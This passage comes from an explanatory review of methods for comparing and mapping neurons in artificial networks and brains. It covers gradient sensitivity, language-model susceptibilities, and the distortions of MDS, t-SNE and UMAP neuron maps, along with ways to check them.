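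The neurons in a third invented pair, $\max(0, x_1)$ and $\max(0, -x_1)$, both depend only on $x_1$ but never fire together. Lange and colleagues' score for them is 0 because at least one of the gradients is zero on every image. If we instead compare the sets of all directions to which each neuron is ever sensitive, the two sets match perfectly.

Wingert, Parida and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional neural network models describe the encoding subspace of local circuits*, made a comparison of this second kind in the auditory cortex of four ferrets. They recorded individual neurons while the animals listened to natural sounds. Because a living neuron's gradient can't be computed directly, they fitted a convolutional network to predict each neuron's firing and took the gradient of the prediction at every moment. They then used PCA to reduce each neuron's gradients to a few patterns of sound.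 In the primary auditory cortex, about seven patterns on average accounted for more than 90 percent of the variance. A new model given only these patterns predicted the firing almost as well as the full network.

Wingert and colleagues measured the overlap between two neurons' sensitivity patterns on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The median was 0.50 for neurons at the same recording site and 0.39 for neurons at different sites. But the responses of neurons at the same site were only weakly correlated, with a median correlation of 0.18 in the model's predictions and 0.092 in the recordings. Neighbouring neurons tended to be sensitive to the same features of sound but to fire for different combinations of them. A sensitivity map would place such neurons somewhat closer together than a response map, which would scatter them.

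The gap between 0.50 and 0.39 is modest. The gradients also come from the fitted network, which is only a model of the cells. Neurons fitted together share most of that network's layers, which could make them look more alike than they are. Wingert and colleagues therefore fitted a single network to two or three sites at once for this comparison, so that any bias from sharing layers would apply to both kinds of pair.

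### Comparing whole layers by their sensitivity

Multiplying the Jacobian $J$ by its transpose $J^{T}$ (the same table with rows and columns swapped) gives a different matrix in each order. $JJ^{T}$ has one row and one column per neuron and contains the dot products in Lange and colleagues' score. $J^{T}J$ has one row and one column per input number and adds up the contributions of all the neurons. For a small change $v$ to the input, $v^{T}J^{T}Jv$ is the squared distance that the layer's vector of activations moves.

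*Beyond Activation Alignment* (Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani, 2026) uses $J^{T}J$ to compare whole layers or populations, not single neurons. This summary cannot be turned into a neuron map because, like the distances between inputs, it stays the same when the activations are rotated, even though rotation changes what each neuron does.

The method starts with a choice of $k$ directions in which the input may change. Averaging $J^{T}J$ over the inputs, restricted to those directions, gives a $k$ by $k$ table $G$ for each layer. Apart from a small correction that keeps the calculation stable, the similarity of layers $A$ and $B$ is

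$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\left\lVert \log\left(G_A^{-1/2}\,G_B\,G_A^{-1/2}\right)\right\rVert\right).$$

With a single direction, if the average squared movement is 1 in one layer and 4 in the other, the similarity is 1/4. Layers that react equally to every chosen change have a similarity of 1.

Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani first tested the score on ten small convolutional networks with the same design, trained separately on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each of eight layers in one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another. Guessing would be correct 12.5 percent of the time. With their score, they found the corresponding layer 85.1 percent of the time using 768 random directions, and 93.8 percent using the 768 directions in which the photographs vary most. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a standard score based on activations, reached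 94.4 percent, so using gradients did not improve the matching here. When the researchers removed differences in the total amount of sensitivity, the accuracy of their score fell to 55.7 percent with the random directions and 78.1 percent with the others, because much of the matching had relied on how strongly each layer reacts, regardless of the change.

Gradients were more informative about networks trained in different ways. The researchers compared ordinary networks with networks trained on images altered to fool them. They used the difference between the groups' average sensitivities to work out distortions that one group should react to more than the other. These distortions separated the groups on new images better than random distortions and two other controls did. The effect was much weaker when the comparison was between two of the methods for training on altered images.

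They also applied the score to public recordings from the visual cortex of mice that had seen 120 gratings, which differed in angle, stripe spacing and phase (the position of the stripes). They used differences between responses to neighbouring gratings in place of gradients. The task was to identify which of six visual areas a recording came from by finding the most similar recording from another mouse. The score was right 45.8 percent of the time, compared with 28.8 percent for CKA and about 17 percent for guessing. This version of the score also gave less weight to directions in which the cells' responses were noisy. Without that adjustment, its accuracy was only 22.2 percent, so gradients alone do not explain its advantage over CKA. When the task was to identify the depth of a recording within the primary visual cortex, CKA did slightly better, at 48.3 percent compared with 46.6 percent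 for the score.

The choice of changes affected the results for the mice, as it does for skis and snow. Using only changes in stripe spacing and phase raised the accuracy of identifying visual areas to 50.0 percent, so including changes in angle had made the areas harder to tell apart.

### Where gradients mislead

A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to an input. The neuron $\max(0, x_1 - 5)$ has a gradient of zero at $x_1 = 4.9$, although an increase of 0.2 would switch it on. A ReLU neuron that fires on 5 percent of images has a zero gradient on the other 95 percent, so its sensitivity profile is as sparse as its response profile. Two such neurons can look dissimilar just because they fire on different images.

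One remedy is to take the gradient of the weighted sum inside the neuron, before the function that cuts it off. For the cat and dog neurons, these sums are $50s$ and $-50s$, so their gradients are large and exactly opposite. However, the next layer receives only the function's output, so a profile based on the sum includes sensitivity that has no effect on the rest of the network.

Gradients can also be noisy. Consider a neuron with the activation $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$. Its output is always within 0.01 of $x$, so for most purposes it can be treated as $x$. But its slope is $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, which swings between −9 and 11 as $x$ changes by about 0.003. A gradient taken at a single point could have the wrong sign and nine times the right size. Averaging the slopes at many nearby points gives about 1, but takes more computation.

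Larger changes avoid some of these problems, but testing all combinations of them quickly takes too much computation. Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, used Sobol analysis, which varies all the inputs over their whole range and estimates how much of the variation in the output is due to each. Their network predicted diabetes from eight inputs, such as glucose level and age. Even for this network they used up to 65,536 sample points, and they consider the method practically impossible for large image networks.

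For VGG16, they instead changed one pixel value at a time and measured the change in the overall size of a block's activations. This measure can miss changes in single neurons, because the overall size stays the same if one neuron goes from 1 to 0 while another goes from 0 to 1. A pixel's effect shrank with depth, and the scale of the researchers' sensitivity maps fell about 100-fold from the first block to the fifth. A map of neurons from several layers would therefore need normalised gradients, for the same reason that it needs normalised activations.

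### Susceptibilities: changing the data instead of the input

Text poses a further problem, because no small change turns the word "cat" into "dog". Researchers can take gradients with respect to the numbers that represent a word inside a language model, but the values between those for "cat" and those for "dog" don't correspond to any word. Susceptibilities avoid this problem by measuring how a part of the network would adjust if the mix of training data changed slightly, for example to include a little more legal writing.

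Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, estimate this without retraining the network. They generate many slightly altered versions of the trained weights, using a procedure that resembles training with added random noise and favours versions that still predict well. Let $L$ be the network's loss, its average prediction error over all the text, and let $\ell_{xy}$ be its error in predicting the token $y$ after the context $x$. For a component $C$ of the network, $\phi_C$ is the rise in $L$ when only the weights of $C$ vary. The susceptibility of $C$ to that token is

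$$\chi^{C}_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\left(\phi_C,\; \ell_{xy} - L\right).$$

Baker and colleagues prove that this covariance is proportional to the rate at which the average of $\phi_C$ would change if the token became more common in the data. Once the average over tokens has been subtracted, a negative value means that changes to the component that harm the network's predictions in general also make this token harder to predict, which suggests that the component helps to predict it. A positive value suggests that the component hinders that prediction.

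They studied a language model with 3 million weights, made up of two layers of eight attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Their table has one row for each token in its context and one column for each head. They ran PCA on each layer separately, so each point in the analysis is a token in context. The plots of the components show one value per attention head, and none of the plots shows neurons.

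The first principal component, which was nearly the same for every head, accounted for 95 percent of the variance in one layer and 99 percent in the other. The second accounted for less than 2 percent in either layer, but it separated the "induction circuit", a group of heads known to continue repeated sequences, from the other heads. If "the cat" has appeared earlier in a text, these heads help predict "cat" the next time "the" appears. The same was true of four models trained from different random starting points.

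The researchers also compared susceptibilities with ablation, which here meant switching a head off and measuring how much worse the model predicted each token. The correlation was close to zero for the two heads and two text collections they show. They conclude that susceptibilities contain new information. The low correlation also means that a strong susceptibility does not show that the model needs the head for that token.

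*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) used UMAP to plot the same kind of data for the same model. Each of the 260,000 points is a token in context, placed according to its 16 susceptibilities, one per head. The points form a long, thin body that the researchers call the "rainbow serpent", after the colours they gave to different kinds of token. Its length follows the dominant first component. Between training steps 9,000 and 17,500, as the induction circuit formed, the body grew thicker and repeated sequences moved to one side.

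The picture also revealed a new structure, a "fin" made of spaces that follow other spaces. Points farther out on the fin have more spaces before them on average, which suggests that the model had learned to count spaces. Wang and colleagues do not know how it does so. They kept only features that appeared across a wide range of UMAP settings, and the fin developed in all four models. It may still depend on how this model's text is divided into tokens, since many spaces were separate tokens.

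Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, extended the method to a model with 14 million weights and to 780,000 tokens in context. They looked for clusters in the full set of susceptibilities and used UMAP only for illustration. They found 510 clusters, such as words that start a sentence or brackets that follow a function name. Half of the clusters matched a feature found by sparse autoencoders in a related model, which is good evidence that they are not just a product of the method. The clusters are still groups of tokens, so the result is a map of inputs, like the activation atlas.

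How far the estimates predict real training is less certain. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that susceptibilities come from sampling around the trained weights. They do not show whether the network would respond the same way each time if training continued.

Reading the table by columns would give a map of components, with 16 points for the small model. A map of neurons is possible in principle, because Baker and colleagues define a component as any subset of the weights, including those of a single neuron. But each component needs its own round of sampling. For a model with 1.4 billion weights, analysing all 384 attention heads at one moment in training cost about $5,000, or about $13 per head. At that price, 100,000 neurons would cost about $1.3 million.

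## Turning distances between neurons into a picture

A layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairwise distances, but a flat picture of it has only 1,024 coordinates. Except in rare cases, no arrangement on the page can reproduce every distance, so the projection method determines which distances are accurate.

### A neuron map from start to finish

Rauber and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, until it recognised 99.6 percent of the test images. They then showed it 2,000 test images and recorded the activations of the 512 neurons in its last hidden layer. For each pair of neurons, they calculated the correlation $r$ between their activations across the images and took $1 - |r|$ as the distance. They used multidimensional scaling (MDS) to turn these distances into positions on a plane. They did not use the digit labels to calculate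 the distances or the positions.

The uncoloured map showed only some ill-defined clusters. The researchers then coloured each neuron by how well it separates 8s from all other digits. They measured this with extremely randomised trees, a method that builds many partly random decision trees and scores neurons by how well they separate the classes. In the trained network, the best neurons for recognising an 8 lay close together, whereas before training, when the weights were random, the best ones were scattered across the map. The same was true for the other digits.

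Rauber and colleagues conclude that training creates sets of closely related neurons that work together. The maps support the first part of this conclusion, although the grouping follows partly from the choice of colours. If two neurons each have a correlation of size $\rho$ with the label "8 or not 8", the size of their correlation with each other must be at least $2\rho^2 - 1$. For $\rho = 0.9$ this is 0.62, so the neurons are at most 0.38 apart. For $\rho = 0.3$ the bound is negative, so the neurons can be uncorrelated. Strong detectors of the same digit must therefore be close together, but weak ones need not be, and an untrained layer probably has only weak ones. Testing whether the neurons work together requires a separate experiment, such as switching them off.

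The researchers made a second map from a network trained on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They gave each neuron the colour of the digit it separates best, with a stronger colour for a higher score. The neurons formed compact, single-colour clusters that almost divided the layer into one group per digit. But the researchers scaled the scores separately for each digit, so a neuron can have a strong colour even if it separates its digit poorly, as long as the other neurons of that colour do worse.

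The colours are also coarser than the neurons' responses. Neuron 460 had the colour for the digit 3, but it responded mainly to 3s on a light background and hardly to 3s on a dark one. It also responded to a 5 that was on a light background and looked rather like a 3.

Rauber and colleagues used t-SNE, which mainly keeps neighbours together, for their maps of images. They chose MDS for the neurons because it is designed to preserve all the distances, large and small, and because in preliminary trials it arranged neurons that recognise the same class more coherently. The second reason slightly weakens the evidence that such neurons group together, because the method was chosen partly for producing that grouping. The comparison before and after training is less affected because both maps used the same method.

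### Multidimensional scaling

If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the profiles of neurons $i$ and $j$, and $y_i$ and $y_j$ are their positions on the page, MDS looks for the positions that minimise

$$\sum_{i<j}\left(d_{ij} - \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert\right)^2.$$

This sum is called the stress. A 10 percent error in a distance of 1 adds a hundred times as much to the stress as a 10 percent error in a distance of 0.1. MDS therefore tends to preserve the overall arrangement better than the distances between the closest neighbours. An older variant, classical MDS, gives the same picture as PCA when the distances are Euclidean.

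A flat picture can't always preserve the distances between neurons. For example, four neurons with no correlation between them are all at distance 1 from each other, but at most three points on a plane can all be the same distance apart. The arrangement with the least stress is a square with sides of 0.85 and diagonals of 1.21, so neurons at opposite corners look 41 percent farther apart than neurons along a side.

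This happens on a larger scale in real data. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, note that distances between points with many coordinates tend to be nearly equal, so MDS has little variation to reproduce. When they applied MDS to the genomes of 3,450 people from 26 populations, they got a disc in which the populations barely separated. A layer with many weakly correlated neurons is likely to give a similar disc, because $1 - |r|$ is close to 1 for most pairs, and a neuron's place near the middle or the edge of that disc may mean very little.

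### t-SNE and UMAP

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which dates from 2008, replaces distances with shares of closeness. From the point of view of neuron $i$, the share of neuron $j$ is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

The width $\sigma_i$ controls how quickly the shares fall with distance. The user sets it indirectly by choosing the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that get a substantial share. If 30 neurons had equal shares and all the others had none, the perplexity would be 30. For each neuron, the program finds the width that gives the chosen perplexity. It then combines the two shares for each pair of neurons into $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$, where $n$ is the number of neurons.

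On the page, closeness follows a different formula, with a slower decline at long range:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}.$$

t-SNE moves the points to minimise

$$\sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

Pairs with a large $p_{ij}$ dominate this sum, so the main penalty is for separating true neighbours. For neurons that are not neighbours, $p_{ij}$ is almost zero whether they are moderately or extremely different, so the distance between two faraway clusters on the page contains little information about how different their neurons are. The size of a cluster is also unreliable, because neurons in a tight group get a smaller width than neurons in a loose group, which makes the two groups look about equally compact.

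UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), which appeared in 2018, links each neuron to its $k$ nearest neighbours and gives each link a weight. As the review *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* explains, UMAP then looks for a layout with similar links, using a measure of mismatch called cross-entropy. If $v_{ij}$ is the weight of a link in the data and $w_{ij}$ is its weight on the page, both between 0 and 1, the mismatch is

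$$\sum_{i<j}\left[v_{ij}\log\frac{v_{ij}}{w_{ij}} + (1-v_{ij})\log\frac{1-v_{ij}}{1-w_{ij}}\right].$$

The first term pulls linked neurons together and the second pushes unlinked ones apart. According to de Bodt and colleagues, UMAP differs from t-SNE mainly in its stronger pull, which makes its clusters tighter and the gaps between them clearer. Diffusion maps and M-PHATE also start from a network of neighbours, but they measure closeness by random walks along its links. Diffusion maps are the basis of the encoding manifold, and M-PHATE follows neurons through training.

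De Bodt and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets: encyclopedia paragraphs, human genomes and two sets of cells. t-SNE kept the largest share of each point's ten nearest neighbours, while PCA and MDS gave the highest correlation between true distances and distances on the page. None of the datasets contained neuron responses, but the pattern is what one would expect from the formulas.

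### Settings and starting positions

The perplexity in t-SNE and the neighbour count in UMAP set the scale of the structure that appears. A small value can break a smooth cloud of points into fragments, and a large one can merge separate groups. Neuron maps often have few points, so ordinary settings can be too large for them. For example, a perplexity of 30 covers about a quarter of a layer with 128 neurons.

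MDS, t-SNE and UMAP all start with an arrangement of points and improve it in small steps. They can stop at an arrangement that no small step improves, even though a much better one exists. The result therefore depends on the starting positions and, if those are random, on the seed, the number that fixes the computer's random choices. Rauber and colleagues warn that some of the outliers in their t-SNE maps of images might not appear with different starting positions.

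A common remedy is to start from a PCA of the data, which makes the picture repeatable and usually improves the large-scale layout. However, a fixed start can hide that another reasonable start would have given a different picture. Rotating or mirroring any of these maps leaves the distances between points unchanged, so left, right, top and bottom have no meaning.

### Spreading the neurons evenly

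A scatter plot shows where neurons are but not how they respond to a given input. *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps* (Krug, Ratul and colleagues, 2022) shows both in coloured maps modelled on those neuroscientists make of the scalp from EEG recordings. Each neuron's profile is its average activation for each class, minus its average over all the classes. For a channel, the profile also keeps the average at each image position. The researchers compute one layout from these profiles and draw it once per class, with red for neurons that are more active than usual and blue for less active ones. They blend the colours to fill the space between the points.

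Because of this blending, gaps in the layout can mislead. In a t-SNE layout of a digit classifier, the colour of the active neurons spread into the empty space around them, making them look like the majority when they were not. Krug and colleagues therefore added a step that treats the neurons as particles, pushing them apart where they crowd and pulling them together to close gaps.

They tried 11 layout methods on the 128 neurons of a small digit classifier, kept those that gave round, evenly filled maps, and compared these numerically over 100 repetitions. One test measured how much a picture changed after blurring or shrinking, since a picture with large areas of similar colour changes little. Another counted the patches of strong colour, and a few large patches scored better than many small ones. UMAP followed by even spreading came first on every measure for a convolutional network.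 For a fully connected network, it did about as well as t-SNE followed by spreading when pictures were blurred or shrunk, and clearly better on patches.

These tests favour pictures that are easy to read and don't compare the layout with the original distances. Spreading the points also removes any gaps, real or not, so the maps can't show whether groups of neurons are separate. They are better suited to comparing classes. In one trial, Krug and colleagues relabelled 90 percent of the T-shirts in a set of test images as trousers. The map for the "trousers" images the network got wrong closely resembled the map for the T-shirts it got right, which exposed the false labels.

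### Sorting the neurons into a list

*Rastermap* (Stringer, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) sorts the neurons into a single list instead of placing them on a plane. Displaying the response matrix in this order lets a reader see the responses directly and judge whether neighbouring neurons respond alike.

The algorithm first divides the neurons into about 100 clusters with similar activity. It compares the clusters at several time delays, so a cluster that regularly fires just before another counts as similar to it. It then reorders the clusters in a list until their table of similarities resembles a target table, in which similarity falls gradually with distance along the list and is especially high between immediate neighbours. Finally, it gives each neuron its own place among the sorted clusters.

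Real recordings have no known correct order, so Stringer and colleagues tested Rastermap on simulated neurons. They shuffled five groups of neurons and checked how well each method restored the order. One score was the share of triplets, sets of three neurons from one group, that came out in the right order. Another measured how many neurons from other groups ended up in between. Over ten simulations, Rastermap ordered more triplets correctly than any other method in three of the groups. In the other two, which responded to flashed stimuli, it did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP. Its results also varied less across random seeds than t-SNE's. The test somewhat favours Rastermap, because two of the groups fired in sequence and the researchers designed the algorithm with such sequences in mind.

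The researchers also sorted the neurons of artificial networks that play Atari games. For a network playing Pong, the sorted list showed a wave of activity for each volley, with one set of neurons active while the ball moved right and another while it moved left.

The method worked less well on AlexNet's responses to 5,000 natural images. A neuron's response to an image can depend on position, angle, level of detail and other properties, but a list can order neurons by only one of them. In a simulation with just two properties, the list wound back and forth across the plane of neurons. Neurons next to each other on the list were similar, but many similar neurons were far apart on it. Stringer and colleagues recommend other methods for data like these.

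### The dispute over t-SNE and UMAP

Biologists, who routinely use these plots to display cells by the activity of thousands of genes, have argued about them for years. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the data with its 30 nearest neighbours in the plot. The average Jaccard distance, which is one minus the fraction of neighbours in either set that appear in both, was consistently above 0.7, so a typical cell kept fewer than about 14 of its 30 neighbours. UMAP also broke up a "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, and at some settings turned it into separate islands.

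Chari and Pachter's best-known demonstration was a network that arranges cells in the shape of an elephant. The elephant preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. They concluded that such plots do more harm than good when people use them to explore data.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant's scores but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP do not aim to preserve. When they looked at neighbourhoods instead, a cell's neighbours in t-SNE and UMAP plots predicted its type correctly more than 90 percent of the time, compared with less than 62 percent for PCA and the elephant. t-SNE and UMAP also kept between 15 and 40 percent of each cell's ten nearest neighbours, while PCA and the elephant kept less than 5 percent.

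The cell types in this comparison came from earlier clustering, which could favour methods that display clusters. So Lause and colleagues repeated the analysis on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion.

Both sides agree that the plots distort distances and that nobody should use the positions for further calculations, but they disagree about whether the plots are a good place to look for ideas. De Bodt and colleagues, 21 specialists including one of UMAP's creators, compare the plots to microscopes and report that a plot of research abstracts revealed unexpected clusters of retracted papers. They also say that a pattern in a plot should prompt an investigation but never serve as evidence for a conclusion.

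The defence applies only partly to neuron maps. Biologists can often confirm a cell's type by other means, so they can check whether neighbours on the map have the same type. Neurons in a trained network rarely have such independent labels. The digit colours used by Rauber and colleagues are a partial substitute, because MDS did not use the digit labels and a random distortion would be unlikely to sort neurons by digit.

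Lause and colleagues also found that cell types were much more clearly separated in the plots than in the original data. They take this as a sign that distances in thousands of dimensions are a poor guide. The same result would appear if the plots exaggerated the separation.

### How t-SNE exaggerates clusters

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) measures separation with the silhouette score. A point's score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The average over all points is near 1 when clusters are tight and far apart, and near 0 when they are barely separated.

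They prove that for any clustered dataset there is another that has a silhouette score arbitrarily close to zero and gives exactly the same t-SNE pictures at every perplexity. This is because adding a constant $c$ to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and denominator of $p_{j|i}$ by the same factor, $\exp(-c/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels out. Multiplying all the distances by a constant also has no effect, because the widths $\sigma_i$ scale by the same constant.

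Suppose the correlation is 0.9 between neurons in the same group and 0 between neurons in different groups, and the squared distance is $2-2r$, as it is for normalised profiles. Dividing every correlation by 100 turns each squared distance $D$ into $0.01D + 1.98$, so t-SNE gives the same picture. The islands remain even though neurons in the same group now have a correlation of only 0.009, which makes the response of one almost useless for predicting the response of another. A researcher would need a huge input set to measure such weak correlations, because correlations of about 0.02 arise by chance with 2,000 images.

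The same property can be useful, because independent noise in each neuron adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE in effect removes that amount. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that this may help t-SNE find groups that noise would otherwise hide. A plot can therefore group neurons correctly without showing how strongly they are related.

Nearly equal distances cause a further problem. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points, all the same distance apart, and changed the squared distances by about 1 percent. t-SNE produced completely different pictures depending on the changes. They prove that points with nearly equal distances can produce any picture t-SNE can produce. A layer of weakly correlated neurons comes close to this case.

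Adding a single point can also spoil a t-SNE plot. The researchers started with 400 points, each with 2,000 coordinates, in two clusters that t-SNE displayed correctly. They then added one point at the average of all the others. It became the nearest neighbour of most of the original points, and the clusters disappeared from the plot. The extra point made little difference in PCA.

A silent neuron could have this effect on a neuron map, which is another reason to remove silent neurons first. Its normalised profile is undefined, and if the software fills it with zeros, the neuron is at distance 1 from every other neuron, while two uncorrelated neurons are 1.41 apart. The silent neuron would then be the nearest neighbour of every neuron that has no correlation above 0.5 with any other.

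t-SNE also hides unusual points. Every point needs some neighbours on the page, however remote it is in the data. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart and t-SNE mixed them in with the rest. A neuron unlike any other in its layer could likewise look like an ordinary member of a group.

The theorems are about t-SNE, but Bergam and colleagues ran some of the same tests on UMAP. UMAP also gave similar pictures for strongly and weakly clustered data, and very different pictures for points at nearly equal distances from one another. Adding a single point distorted the picture less than in t-SNE, but adding several could change the shapes of the clusters considerably.

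### Gaps where the data have none

Another distortion affects points that lie between two groups. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, drew 500 points from two overlapping clouds and made a t-SNE plot, which showed two well-separated clusters. They then held the plot fixed and calculated where a new point would appear in it as they moved that point in a straight line from the centre of one cloud to the centre of the other. Between 47 and 48 percent of the way, the point's position in the plot jumped from one cluster to the other.

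The original points already lay on a plane, so t-SNE didn't have to discard any dimensions. The gap came from its objective. On a neuron map, the same kind of gap would make a neuron with mixed responses look like a clear member of one group.

With a perplexity of 5 instead of 50, the plot also broke into many small fragments. An added point then tended to get stuck in one of many small dips in the mismatch that were unrelated to groups in the data.

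The calculation assumes that adding one point hardly moves the others. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, with 1,000 to 5,000 points, removing a point changed the layout by only 3 to 7 percent. In the work of Bergam and colleagues, however, a single point destroyed two clusters. Neuron maps may be closer to that case, since they often have a few hundred points with thousands of coordinates each.

Some distortions are unavoidable with any method. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) proves that in many cases no layout with a fixed, small number of dimensions can keep all neighbours close and all other points apart.

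A flat map can misplace neurons when one of them is polysemantic, meaning that it responds strongly to several unrelated kinds of input. For example, suppose one neuron adds up six unrelated signals in equal amounts, and six other neurons each carry one of the signals. The mixed neuron has a correlation of 0.41 with each of the six, which are uncorrelated with one another, so each of the six is closer to the mixed neuron than to the other five. In a plane, at most five points can each be closer to a central point than to any of the others, so any flat map of these seven neurons must misplace at least one.

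### Checking a map

Rauber and colleagues advise users to measure the quality of a projection and to discard any part that scores badly, but they give no score for their own neuron maps. For MDS, the usual score is found by dividing the stress by the sum of the squared true distances and taking the square root. It is 0 for a perfect map and 0.17 for the square of four uncorrelated neurons. A Shepard diagram gives more detail by plotting the distance on the page against the true distance for every pair. If the points rise along a narrow band, long and short distances are both in the right order.

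Stress is a poor test of t-SNE and UMAP, which by design give up accuracy in long distances. A fairer test is neighbourhood preservation, the share of each neuron's $k$ nearest neighbours that are still among its $k$ nearest in the picture. Placing 512 neurons at random would preserve about 2 percent of the ten nearest neighbours, so a score of 30 percent is much better than chance even though most of the neighbours are wrong.

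Trustworthiness takes into account how wrong the false neighbours are. Let $U_k(i)$ be the set of neurons that are among the $k$ nearest to neuron $i$ on the page but not in the data, and let $r(i,j)$ be the true rank of neuron $j$ among the neighbours of $i$. For $n$ neurons, with $k$ less than half of $n$, trustworthiness is

$$T(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_i\sum_{j\in U_k(i)}\bigl(r(i,j)-k\bigr).$$

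With $k = 10$, a false neighbour that is really the 11th nearest adds 1 to the sum, and one that is the 500th nearest adds 490. A companion score, continuity, penalizes true neighbours that the map has separated in the same way.

One score for a whole map can hide bad regions, so it helps to score each neuron too. Liu and colleagues offer two such scores. The perturbation score measures how far a point moves on the map when its data change moderately, which identifies points that may really lie between clusters. The singularity score measures how sensitive a point's position is to extremely small changes, which reveals false fragments. They suggest raising the perplexity until the largest singularity scores stop falling quickly. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* presents software for exploring where a t-SNE or UMAP plot has distorted the distances.

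Repeating the projection with different seeds shows which groups depend on the random start. A group should appear with every seed before it is trusted, but this is not sufficient evidence, because the objective can produce the same distortion every time, such as the gap between the two overlapping clouds. Resampling the images, as Yan and colleagues did for neuron labels, tests whether the groups depend on particular inputs.

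Shuffling the responses shows what the method produces when neurons are unrelated. The shuffle puts each neuron's column of the response matrix into a random order, separately from the others. Each neuron keeps its own activations, but any relationship between neurons disappears. If maps of the shuffled matrix have clusters as clear as those in the real map, the real clusters are not evidence of anything. The shuffle is worth repeating several times, because the shuffled neurons are nearly equidistant and t-SNE is very unstable on such data. Liu and colleagues describe two existing tools, EMBEDR and scDEED, that use random permutations in a similar way to find unreliable points. Clearer clusters in the real map show only that the neurons' responses are related in some way, not that they form separate groups.

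De Bodt and colleagues recommend testing for groups by clustering the data before reducing them to two dimensions, and using the plot only for display. A researcher can cluster the neurons by their full profiles, calculate the silhouette score from the original distances, then colour the map by cluster. If the colours match the islands on the map, that gives some support for the groups but does not independently confirm them. Chari and Pachter note that common software for cell data gives the same network of neighbours to both the clustering and the plotting algorithm, so an error in that network affects both. A stronger test is to find the clusters using half of the images, then check on the other half whether neurons in the same cluster still correlate more with each other than with the rest.

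## Clusters or a continuum: retina, cortex and image classifiers

Biologists have independent evidence about which cells in a mouse's retina belong to the same type, so they can check whether the clusters on a map of its neurons are real. In *Population encoding of stimulus features along the visual hierarchy*, Dyballa, Rudzite and colleagues (2024) made such a map and found clusters that matched known types. When they applied the same procedure to the mouse's visual cortex, the neurons formed a continuum, while the neurons of several image classifiers formed even clearer clusters than the retina's. They conclude that these networks are "more like big retinas than little brains".

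### How to build an encoding manifold

The researchers call their map an encoding manifold; in mathematics, a manifold is a smooth shape such as a curve or a surface. The map places neurons close together if they respond to the same stimuli with the same time course. A neuron that fires briefly when a pattern appears can be far from one that fires for as long as the pattern lasts, even if both respond to the same patterns.

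The procedure starts from a three-way table, or tensor, because an ordinary response matrix has no separate place for time. The entry $T_{ist}$ is the response of neuron $i$ to stimulus $s$ at time $t$. Non-negative tensor factorisation approximates the tensor as a sum of $R$ components:

$$T_{ist} \approx \tilde T_{ist} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \lambda_r\, n_{ir}\, p_{sr}\, q_{tr}.$$

For component $r$, the numbers $n_{ir}$ give each neuron's share in it, $p_{sr}$ the stimuli that bring it out, and $q_{tr}$ its time course. Each of these three lists is a vector of length 1, and $\lambda_r$ is the component's overall size. The algorithm looks for the values that minimise

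$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,s,t}\left(T_{ist}-\tilde T_{ist}\right)^2$$

without using any negative numbers. Components can then only add to one another and never cancel out, so each tends to be a recognisable part of the responses.

Suppose one component pairs gratings with a brief burst at the start, and another pairs moving dots with steady firing. Leaving aside the scaling to length 1, a neuron with the values 3 and 0 responds to gratings with a burst of height 3 and ignores the dots. A neuron with the values 3 and 2 has the same burst and also fires steadily at 2 for the dots. These values, multiplied by the sizes of the components, become the neuron's coordinates:

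$$(\lambda_1 n_{i1},\; \lambda_2 n_{i2},\; \dots,\; \lambda_R n_{iR}).$$

Too many components can create false gaps between neurons, and too few can merge neurons that differ. If two components have nearly the same stimuli and timing, the algorithm may assign one to each of two neurons that respond almost identically. For example, if the two components' patterns have a cosine similarity of 0.9, neurons at (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 1.41 apart in these coordinates but only 0.45 apart in their responses. The researchers add components until the variance explained by the neurons' coordinates levels off. They also repeat the factorisation from many random starting points and keep the result with the smallest error.

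They treat the direction of motion differently from the other properties of a stimulus. They join a neuron's responses to all the directions end to end, so that $t$ runs through each direction in turn. They then let the algorithm rotate the order of the directions, which lines up tuning curves of the same shape even when the neurons respond most strongly to different directions.

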